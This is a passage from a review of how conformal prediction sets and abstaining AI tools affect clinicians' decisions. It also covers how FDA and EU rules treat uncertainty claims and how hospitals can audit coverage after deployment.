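All six gains were statistically significant. The sets helped most when they contained one answer. They did not consistently save time, because people also had to read and weigh the options.

Participants seemed to trust the sets about as much as the stated coverage warranted. They chose an answer from the set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases, almost exactly the coverage in each task. This is reassuring but does not show that they rejected the sets that omitted the correct answer. They had also completed 20 practice cases and saw the correct answer after every decision, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one.

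Participants found it harder to choose an answer from the set than to decide whether to trust the set. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer 92% of the time, but participants were right only 59% of the time, so they picked the right answer from at most 64% of the sets that contained it. The model's top answer was right 67% of the time, so participants with sets did worse than the model alone, as they also did in the name task. This may be partly because the researchers withheld the model's ranking and scores.

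Zhang and colleagues set an even harder task, asking 600 people to label photographs from a list of 1,000 possible labels. People had either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The top answer and top ten came with the model's softmax scores. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had made unfamiliar to the model by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. Averaged over all images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a prediction set. For particular types of image, the differences between the three kinds of help were large.

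| Images | Labels in the average set | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For easy images, a set only made people search through labels they did not need. For hard, unfamiliar images, the sets did better than the alternatives because they grew longer and usually still contained the right label, while the top ten labels often did not. But people without any help labelled 52.2% of the images in the last row correctly, so the sets only avoided the harm that the other two displays did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases.

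The experiment did not test what happens when coverage falls sharply. For the hard unfamiliar images that participants saw, nine in ten sets still contained the right label. The researchers report that coverage tended to stay around 80% across different selections of distorted images, far above the 20% to 25% for kidney patients in Boston. Almost half of the participants given sets chose all their answers for unfamiliar images from the set, compared with a quarter of those given the top ten, so sets that usually left out the right answer could have hurt their performance.

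After the task, people given prediction sets said they would pay an average of $1.78 to have them again, although the sets had raised average earnings by only about $0.98. People similarly overvalued the other displays, so this was not specific to displays with a coverage guarantee.

In these experiments, a decision counts as good if the answer turns out to be right. Hullman and colleagues give two reasons why this is a poor standard for medicine. A doctor who suspects melanoma because it is the most likely explanation has reasoned well even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. And when missing a melanoma would be very harmful, the doctor may be right to follow it up even if psoriasis is more likely. A prediction set that prompted more such follow-up could make patients safer while making the doctor's answers look less accurate.

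### Equal coverage can mean unequal help

Using a separate threshold for each group is a standard way to fix uneven coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked whether separate thresholds also make people's decisions fairer. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: recognising occupations in photographs of people of different ages, occupations in written biographies of men and women, and emotions in recordings of male and female voices. The prediction sets had a 90% coverage target and used either one threshold for all groups or a separate one for each.

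For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. The table shows the largest group improvement divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | 1.01 | 1.28 |

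Separate thresholds for each group made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, coverage under a single threshold differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups, and average set size by 0.75 labels. Separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap to 2.6 points but widened the gap in set size to 3.16 labels, because raising coverage for a group that the model classifies less accurately requires larger sets. Human accuracy followed set size much more closely than coverage. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with the separate-threshold sets than with no help, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

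The same mechanism could operate in dermatology. When Lu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each skin type, the differences in set size nearly tripled. Cresswell and colleagues' experiment shows that equal coverage does not guarantee equal benefit, but their recommendation to aim for equal set sizes instead suits the experiment better than a clinic. Their participants had to choose exactly one answer, and every error counted the same. A doctor can order a test that distinguishes several candidates, and a longer list may be worth reading if it includes a cancer that a shorter one would omit. Equal set sizes would also leave patients in the group that is harder to classify with more missed diagnoses.

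### When the tool withholds its answer

Much of the case for abstention depends on clinicians deciding as if the tool did not exist when it withholds a prediction. The safety of the prostate tool tested by Olsson and colleagues, for example, depends on what pathologists do with the biopsies it flags. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025).

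The clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, alone or in any combination, and then chose treatments. The researchers took 45 cases from hospital records, and at least four physicians made the diagnoses after reviewing the full record. A model trained on chest X-rays and clinical data gave each condition a score from 0 to 100.

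Every clinician first assessed three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores. The other 134 saw some of the scores and, in place of the rest, a message saying that the model deferred to them. The researchers had chosen 28 of the 135 scores to withhold, and the model was right on only about 10% of these. The table gives results for those 28 judgements.

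| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

The ten-point fall in accuracy when clinicians saw wrong scores measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Withholding those scores restored most of the accuracy but changed the kinds of errors clinicians made. Compared with having no AI, they missed about seven more conditions for every 100 that were present and wrongly diagnosed about six fewer for every 100 that were absent. These changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

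In relative terms, missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. A missed treatment for pneumonia or heart failure can be far more dangerous than an unnecessary one, so judging abstention by accuracy alone would make it look better than it is.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to pass a check confirming they understood that it was not. The conditions whose scores were still shown may have come to mind more easily. The message may also have made cases seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

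The researchers in this study chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the correct diagnoses, which no real tool can do. A conformal method would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones, so its benefit would probably be smaller. The unaided cases also always came first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the difference. On the remaining judgements, where the AI was right, it raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to about 85%.

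Prediction sets may produce a stronger version of the same effect. Clinicians may have counted a withheld score against the diagnosis even though it is neutral. A set that omits embolism for the breathless patient does give the doctor a reason to think embolism less likely. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include sets.

### How little evidence comes from clinicians

Very few studies have tested prediction sets on clinicians. The experiments by Cresswell and Zhang and their colleagues used members of the public and everyday tasks. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves randomised trials with radiologists to future work, as well as measuring how the uncertainty display affects their confidence. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) are an exception. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, they study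 how people and AI work together to read heart tracings with conformal prediction. They observe that the interaction between AI advice and the way software presents it to physicians still needs thorough study.

Other trials examine related kinds of uncertainty. Lester, Rowell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with pharmacists, *Effect of uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence models on human reaction time and decision-making*, comparing AI that shows its confidence with AI that gives only a prediction. A trial registered at UCSF compares predicted probabilities with and without 95% confidence intervals, and half of the predictions are deliberately misleading. This could show whether a stated range makes doctors more or less willing to reject a wrong prediction. Doctors may respond differently to a confidence interval around a probability than to a list of diagnoses.

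There is much more evidence on AI advice in general. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 21 dental professionals and students looked for early tooth decay on X-rays. AI support made them more confident even in their wrong decisions, while the accuracy of the more experienced groups did not change significantly. A coverage guarantee could add to this misplaced confidence, but longer prediction sets could also reduce it by reminding doctors that the tool is uncertain. Existing trials do not show which effect is stronger in practice.

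### Display choices that researchers have tested

One option is to let users choose only from the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez in which people chose among 16 labels, either freely or only from the set. With a well-calibrated model, the restriction tended to make decisions more accurate, since it stopped people from overruling a set that usually contained the correct label. In a hospital, the same restriction would prevent doctors from making a correct diagnosis that the set omitted, however strong the other evidence for it, as with the breathless patient's embolism.

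In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI's performance beside its predictions. Their controlled study assigned 272 participants to one of five presentations. Showing the AI's overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system.

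A coverage figure is an overall rate too, so this result suggests that printing "90% coverage" beside every set may do little good. Performance on similar patients is closer to what a doctor wants to know but, like coverage for small groups, it has to be estimated from little data. If the tool was right for 18 of 20 similar patients, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate among such patients is 68% to 99%. Software that displayed only "90% of similar cases" would hide most of that uncertainty.

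Researchers have also tested explanations and the order of events. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment in which 623 members of the public distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and another in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. The AI gave a prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a written rationale from a language model.

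For the public, the written rationale raised accuracy most when the AI was right, by 13.4 percentage points, and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, by 21.1 points. It thus increased their reliance on the AI without helping them tell when it was wrong. Physicians gained most from the plain prediction, although its advantage over the written rationale was not statistically significant.

Wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' final accuracy, which seems to conflict with the ten-point loss that Jabbour and colleagues measured. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, but part of the explanation may be simpler. The physicians worked from a photograph alone, and their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. By contrast, the clinicians in the respiratory failure study began at 66%.

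To test whether the timing of the AI's suggestion mattered, Xu and colleagues had half of the participants diagnose each image before seeing the suggestion and showed it to the others from the start. Final accuracy was practically the same. Among physicians, the difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about nine points in one direction to five in the other. But seeing the suggestion first led to worse results when it was wrong, and made people more deferential to the AI in most conditions. The largest increase in deference among physicians was 19 percentage points, when the suggestion came with a written rationale.

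The measure of deference is crude, because physicians were classed as deferential if all their correct answers came on images that the AI also got right. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such images both wrong 78% of the time, and so could look deferential. Because the order in which physicians saw the AI was randomized, a difference between those who saw it first and those who saw it later is still informative, but the number classed as deferential is not a reliable count of those who followed the AI blindly.

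The researchers recommend asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first, even though the evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider. A study in the ISRCTN register uses the same order for wrist X-rays. Doctors and nurse practitioners diagnose each case alone, then see either a suggested diagnosis or a short structured report, and may revise their answer.

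A prediction set would fit this way of working. If a doctor had written down pneumonia for the breathless patient, the set {pneumonia, heart failure} would add one more disease to consider. A doctor who had already committed to embolism would find it missing, and would at least have to decide whether sets that omit the correct diagnosis one time in ten are a good enough reason to cancel the scan.

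## What medical device regulators ask about uncertainty

A doctor who distrusts a prediction set can order a scan anyway, but a regulator has to judge the tool before it goes on sale. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance, the FDA asks for measured performance on patients, which a theorem guaranteeing 90% coverage cannot supply. US regulations also define a device's safety by weighing benefit against harm, which coverage does not measure. The concern that a regulator will accept nominal coverage as proof of safety is therefore hypothetical, and the FDA's written requests suggest that it would not. But the rules also leave gaps that could allow an unchecked coverage claim to reach doctors.

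### Three things called uncertainty

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 1,000 new patients, and its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 900 of them. "Uncertainty" could mean how far this observed coverage of 90% might be from the tool's true coverage. Another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval for true coverage runs from 88.0% to 91.8%, and testing more patients would narrow it.

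"Uncertainty" could also mean what the tool tells a doctor about one patient. The set {pneumonia, heart failure} shows the model's uncertainty about the breathless patient, and testing the tool on more patients would not shorten the set.

By "uncertainty", regulators often mean doubt about whether a device does more good than harm. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) covers this kind of doubt. Under the regulations it cites, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, given adequate directions and warnings. For a tool that helps diagnose embolisms, that means asking how many embolisms doctors miss and how many needless scans they order when they use it.

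Regulators cannot answer those questions from coverage, because two tools with 90% coverage can do very different amounts of harm, even if the confidence interval around that 90% is very narrow.

The FDA may approve a device for a serious unmet need on less certain evidence of benefit and risk, and require the manufacturer to collect more data afterwards. Congress also lets the agency waive the usual proof of effectiveness for certain devices meant for very small groups of patients, because large trials are hard to run. A coverage theorem would be most tempting as a substitute for evidence in these cases, because it holds for a calibration set of any size. But with few patients, true coverage after a single calibration can also fall furthest below its target.

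The FDA's review requirements also depend on a device's risk. Most low-risk devices need no FDA review before sale. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and can often do so without a clinical study. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. Two tools with the same coverage claim could therefore face very different demands for clinical evidence.

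### What the FDA asks of an AI device

The most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a January 2025 draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling an AI device. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as only a second-tier goal. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top tier for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even a final version would contain recommendations, and manufacturers could take other approaches that satisfy the underlying law.

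Many of the draft's requests would expose weaknesses in a coverage claim.

| What the FDA asks to see | Weakness it could expose |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals for all performance estimates | A test on too few patients |
| Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity | Low coverage in a group that the average hides |
| Results by site and by equipment | Coverage that falls at a new hospital or with another scanner |
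| Sample size and any repeated measurements | Thousands of images from a few dozen patients |
| How experts established the true diagnosis | Wrong or disputed diagnoses in the test data |
| How the developer chose any thresholds | A small or unsuitable calibration set |
| All known limitations | A disease with only a few cases in the training data |

The FDA wants subgroup results because a device that performs well overall can still perform too poorly in one group to be safe for that group. It also wants test data that are independent of the training data, for example from entirely different hospitals.

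These requests would catch large failures more reliably than small ones. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether data represent the intended patients, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If coverage fell sharply at one hospital in ten, three hospitals chosen at random would include none of the affected ones 73% of the time (0.9³).

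Subgroup results can be just as inconclusive. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks for a reasonable number of patients in it but doesn't require enough for a statistically firm answer. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 45 of 50 patients with dark skin, observed coverage is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. A manufacturer that advertised 90% coverage for every skin type would be making a specific claim and would need far more patients.

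The FDA's examples of performance measures are mostly older ones, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom a test flags), specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears) and predictive values. Coverage is not among the examples, though the list is open-ended. The older measures are good at revealing problems that coverage doesn't show. In the intensive-care study by You and colleagues, for example, the decision trees had a sensitivity of only 16.1% when any prediction set that included death was treated as a warning.

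The same measures can be used to identify a tool that avoids mistakes by listing every answer. The useless tool described earlier gives both answers to 90% of patients and a wrong single answer to the rest. Suppose it is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, with the same shares among sick and healthy patients, and any set that includes the disease counts as positive. Then 90 of the 100 sick patients test positive, so sensitivity is 90%. All 900 healthy patients also test positive, so specificity is zero.

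A developer could avoid that embarrassing result by excluding patients who receive both answers from the calculation or counting them as negative. The FDA asks manufacturers to fix their success criteria in advance and justify them clinically, which makes this harder. Manufacturers would also have to justify the coverage target itself, because the use of 90% in other studies does not show that missing one diagnosis in ten is acceptable for this disease.

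Regulators ask for less after a device goes on sale. The FDA acknowledges that an AI device can get worse as patients, diseases or data change, and that testing beforehand may not fully control this risk. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, has also warned that models may drift. Users may not notice, especially when the tool makes a prognosis and a different doctor sees the outcome. Yet the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in submissions for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an older one, unless the rules for that type of device call for it. It may require a plan for a new type of device.

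Manufacturers still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual loss of coverage could easily go unreported. When a tool with a 90% target leaves out an embolism, the doctor can't tell from that case alone whether the miss is one the target allows or a sign that coverage has fallen to 70%. Detecting the drop requires counting misses across cases.

The rules for tools that write text are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for public comment on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

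### How to validate an uncertainty output

The draft guidance has comparatively little on the uncertainty that a tool reports for each patient. The FDA explains that information about the uncertainty of outputs helps its reviewers interpret them. It also suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which test whether a device gives consistent results under the same or slightly different conditions. For example, researchers might scan a patient twice and compare the two prediction sets. This would reveal an unstable tool, but a tool that left the patient's embolism out of both sets would pass.

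One aim of the FDA research programme *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* is to develop ways to quantify uncertainty, convey it to users where appropriate, and measure its effect on them. The agency's scientists want reviewers to be able to assess how well calibrated uncertainty outputs are, and they expect these outputs to improve clinical decisions "when adequately validated". They also point out that the reference diagnoses may be uncertain because experts disagree about them. A stated coverage level would therefore be something for reviewers to check, and disputed diagnoses would make that difficult.

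A developer can easily do part of that check by counting how often the sets contain the right diagnosis among independent patients, at several coverage targets and within each important group. Measuring how the sets affect doctors' decisions takes another kind of study. The FDA distinguishes a device's standalone performance from the performance of the doctor and device together. Coverage is a standalone measure. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, in which doctors assess cases with and without the device.

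This emphasis on the human and the AI as a team comes from principles for good machine learning practice that the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published jointly in 2021. A reader study of prediction sets would help fill the gap in evidence from clinicians. It would have to count missed and unnecessary diagnoses separately, because overall accuracy can hide a rise in missed treatments, as it did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

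The FDA also recommends considering whether users correctly understand and apply the information a device gives them. The draft treats misunderstood information as a safety risk, so a statistically correct label would not be enough. A developer could show doctors a set marked "90% coverage" and ask what the figure means for a particular patient. If most thought it was that patient's chance of having one of the listed diseases, the developer would have identified a risk and need to change the wording or the display.

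### Decision support that escapes device review

None of these requests applies to software that the law does not treat as a medical device. Under the decision support guidance that the FDA issued on January 6, 2026 and replaced with a new version on January 29, software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
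2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, finished test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps most of the tools in the studies above under FDA oversight, because they analyze skin photographs, tissue slides, X-rays or other scans. A tool that uses symptoms and blood test results could be exempt. The kidney-disease models that failed in Eniolade's Boston test used this kind of information, so a product built on similar data might never undergo an FDA review of its coverage.

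The form of a prediction set suits this purpose because the FDA accepts a list of diagnostic options, ranked or unranked, as support for a professional's judgement. However, the FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A tool that listed causes of sudden breathlessness in an emergency department would therefore probably still count as a device, while similar software for patients who have been short of breath for months might not.

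The FDA also treats risk scores differently depending on the timing of the prediction. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant. It still oversees software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate treatment.

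The 2022 version of the guidance classed as a device any software that offered one specific solution instead of a list. Under the 2026 version, such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is diagnostic software that gives a single recommendation when the alternatives are "highly improbable". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that this approach leaves the agency free to change its mind.

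It is unclear how improbable the alternatives must be. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) observe in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that the agency does not define how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is appropriate. It would be a mistake for a developer to treat every singleton conformal prediction set as a case in which the alternatives are improbable enough, since a diagnosis can fall outside the set without being highly improbable, as the breathless patient's embolism did.

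The fourth condition offers some protection against claims made without supporting detail. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, whether the data represent the doctor's patients, and how well the software worked in studies, including any groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also point out missing or unexpected inputs, a warning that would have been useful in the Boston test. A label that promised only "90% coverage" would fall far short of these recommendations.

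But the FDA does not have to check the description before such software goes on sale. The developer first judges whether a product is a device, which can be difficult, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges. Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 changes as a sign that the agency now expects less detailed disclosure. They welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but warn that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if its developer has not validated it properly. On January 7, 2026, the FDA also withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

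It is also uncertain how well machine learning fits these conditions. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. Danzis and Dworkin consider this fairly simple for software that follows written rules, but less clear for systems that find complex patterns in proprietary data. A doctor can look up the guideline behind a written rule, but the only justification for a threshold of 0.82 is the patient data used to set it.

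The FDA's concern with over-reliance also applies to prediction sets. The agency says automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. A set that omits embolism can lead to the second error. More time to review the software's reasoning may help a doctor notice the omission, but not if the doctor believes the set is guaranteed to be complete.

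### Whether a new threshold is a new device

Recalibrating on a hospital's own patients doesn't change the model, but it changes what doctors see. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.82 to 0.65 would remove heart failure from the breathless patient's list. It is hard to argue that this leaves the device unchanged. US rules require a new submission for a cleared device when a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and repeating that process for each of 500 hospitals would be impractical.

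Manufacturers can seek permission in advance for changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

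Conformal recalibration seems well suited to such a plan because it follows a fixed formula. A manufacturer might propose to label 200 consecutive patients at each hospital and set the threshold to give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. It could then test the new threshold on 300 other patients and activate it only if coverage of every dangerous disease met a stated minimum. The impact assessment would have to include longer lists and the extra scans they might cause. Whether the FDA would accept these numbers would presumably depend on the disease.

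Local calibration could also be part of the device's normal operation from the start. In its draft on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe any calibration that users must perform regularly, when to perform it, and how to tell when it has gone wrong or is due again. It also asks who may change a setting such as an alert threshold, and how users can see which setting is active. Explaining how to recognise a faulty calibration would be the hardest of these requirements to meet, because prediction sets can look normal even after coverage has fallen sharply.

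Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold after every confirmed diagnosis. The FDA encourages manufacturers considering models that update automatically or continuously to discuss them with the agency early in development. Reviewers could not approve each new threshold, so they would have to judge the updating rule, its step size, and what happens when diagnoses arrive late or turn out to be wrong.

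Regulation is least settled when a hospital adds conformal prediction to a commercial model without the manufacturer's help. Neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would have examined the resulting prediction sets. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that these are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A threshold that a hospital adds to a commercial model would not fit neatly under those rules either, because the hospital did not develop the model.

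### Accuracy and oversight in European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and manufacturers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices that need assessment by an independent body. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard its output.

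The Act does not prescribe one measure of accuracy for all systems, so a manufacturer might declare 90% coverage. That figure alone would not show how long the lists of possible diagnoses are or which diseases they miss. The Act also calls for information on performance in specific groups of patients, where appropriate, which a hospital could use to check whether the 90% holds for its own patients.

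## Checking coverage after deployment and limiting the harm when it fails

A hospital can start comparing prediction sets with confirmed diagnoses before doctors see any of the tool's output. It has to keep doing so while the tool is in use, because patients and equipment change.

### A silent trial before doctors see the output

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients but its output stays hidden from their doctors, so it cannot affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. Given one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney from the original data, it assigned the higher risk to the obstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial of 523 kidneys, that figure fell to 50%, no better than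 guessing, and the model called every kidney obstructed.

The main cause was the change in file format from JPEG in the original images to PNG in the new ones. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the figure to 85%, and a retrained model reached 91% in a second silent trial. The new patients were also younger, but adding age to the model barely helped. If the tool had produced prediction sets, recalibrating it on the PNG images could have restored coverage only by listing both answers for most children, which would have hidden a fault that was easy to fix.

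*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with 1,052 admissions. The trial did not measure coverage, but a hospital could do so with the same design by storing each prediction set and checking whether it contains the eventual diagnosis. A silent trial cannot show whether doctors make better decisions with the tool. As *TRIAGE* points out, showing that requires a study in which doctors see the tool's output.

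*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, cites an earlier review that found no formal guidance for silent trials. A hospital therefore has to set its own limits, and it should do so before the trial so that the results cannot influence them. It might require the 95% confidence interval for coverage to lie above 85%. A tool that covered 270 of 300 patients would pass, with an interval from 86% to 93%. The hospital also needs limits for set size and for coverage at each site, since pooled figures can hide failures at individual hospitals. Eniolade fixed eight criteria in advance for the kidney-disease models, and none of the models passed.

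Limits for small groups are harder to test. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls. Even if those six were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Among children with swelling in both kidneys, only one kidney was obstructed.

### Too few diagnoses for every task

If a hospital used the same patients' confirmed diagnoses to adjust the model, calibrate the threshold and test the result, the tool would look better than it is. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept these tasks separate in past records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. It used 31 patients to adjust the model's probabilities to the local death rate, 31 to set the threshold for 90% coverage, and 61 to test the tool, and repeated this with 200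 random divisions.

The tool released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only survival. The table gives average results for a model based on clinical data.

| Method | Patients sent for human review | Patients who died but whom the tool had released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, before adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, after adjustment | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for death and survival | 95.6% | 1.7% |

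After the adjustment, coverage of deaths fell from 100% to 61%, but overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Auditors who checked only overall coverage and workload would have approved the change, because it seemed to save more than half of the reviews.

Separate thresholds prevented most of these releases, but mainly by sending nearly everyone for review. A 90% threshold for deaths needs at least nine calibration patients who died. About 77% of the random divisions had fewer, so the tool had to include death in every prediction set. Enlarging the calibration group to 61 patients reduced that share to 1%, but left only 31 patients for testing, about seven of whom had died. A hospital with only 28 deaths in total has too few to train, calibrate and test the tool well.

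### How many confirmed cases an audit needs

Once doctors use the tool, the hospital can audit it by counting how often its sets contain the confirmed diagnosis. For example, it could check 100 independent patients and raise an alarm if the sets contain the diagnosis for 84 or fewer of them.

| True coverage | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 75% | 99% |

This audit usually catches a fall in coverage to 80% but misses a fall to 85% more than half the time. Catching the fall to 85% with similar reliability would take about 350 cases. With 50 cases and an alarm when 40 or fewer are covered, the audit has a 56% chance of catching a fall to 80%.

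A hospital has to confirm diagnoses for 2,000 patients to get 100 cases from a group that makes up 5% of patients. At 200 patients a month, that takes ten months. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, it takes more than four years. A hospital with limited resources can confirm diagnoses for everyone in a small group and only a random sample of other patients, but this does not help with a rare disease that nobody can recognise in advance. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. If ten separate groups each have a 4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about a third.

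### Tests that allow repeated looks

Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that checks 100 new patients every month has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if coverage stays at 90%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they limit the overall chance of a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such tests and confidence intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring.

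A hospital can build a sequential test as a series of bets against the tool. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles the stake whenever a prediction set misses the diagnosis, and multiplies the stake by 8/9 whenever a set includes the diagnosis. If true coverage is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 25 is then at most 1/25, or 4%. The hospital can therefore check after every patient for years and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 25. If coverage is 80% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 80 confirmed cases on average.

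The simple version reacts slowly if coverage falls later. While coverage is 90%, the stake tends to shrink, and after 1,000 patients it will usually be close to zero. If coverage then drops to 80%, the stake takes about 900 more patients to reach 25. The hospital can avoid this delay by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But with resetting, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the hospital has to choose the alarm level according to how often it can tolerate one.

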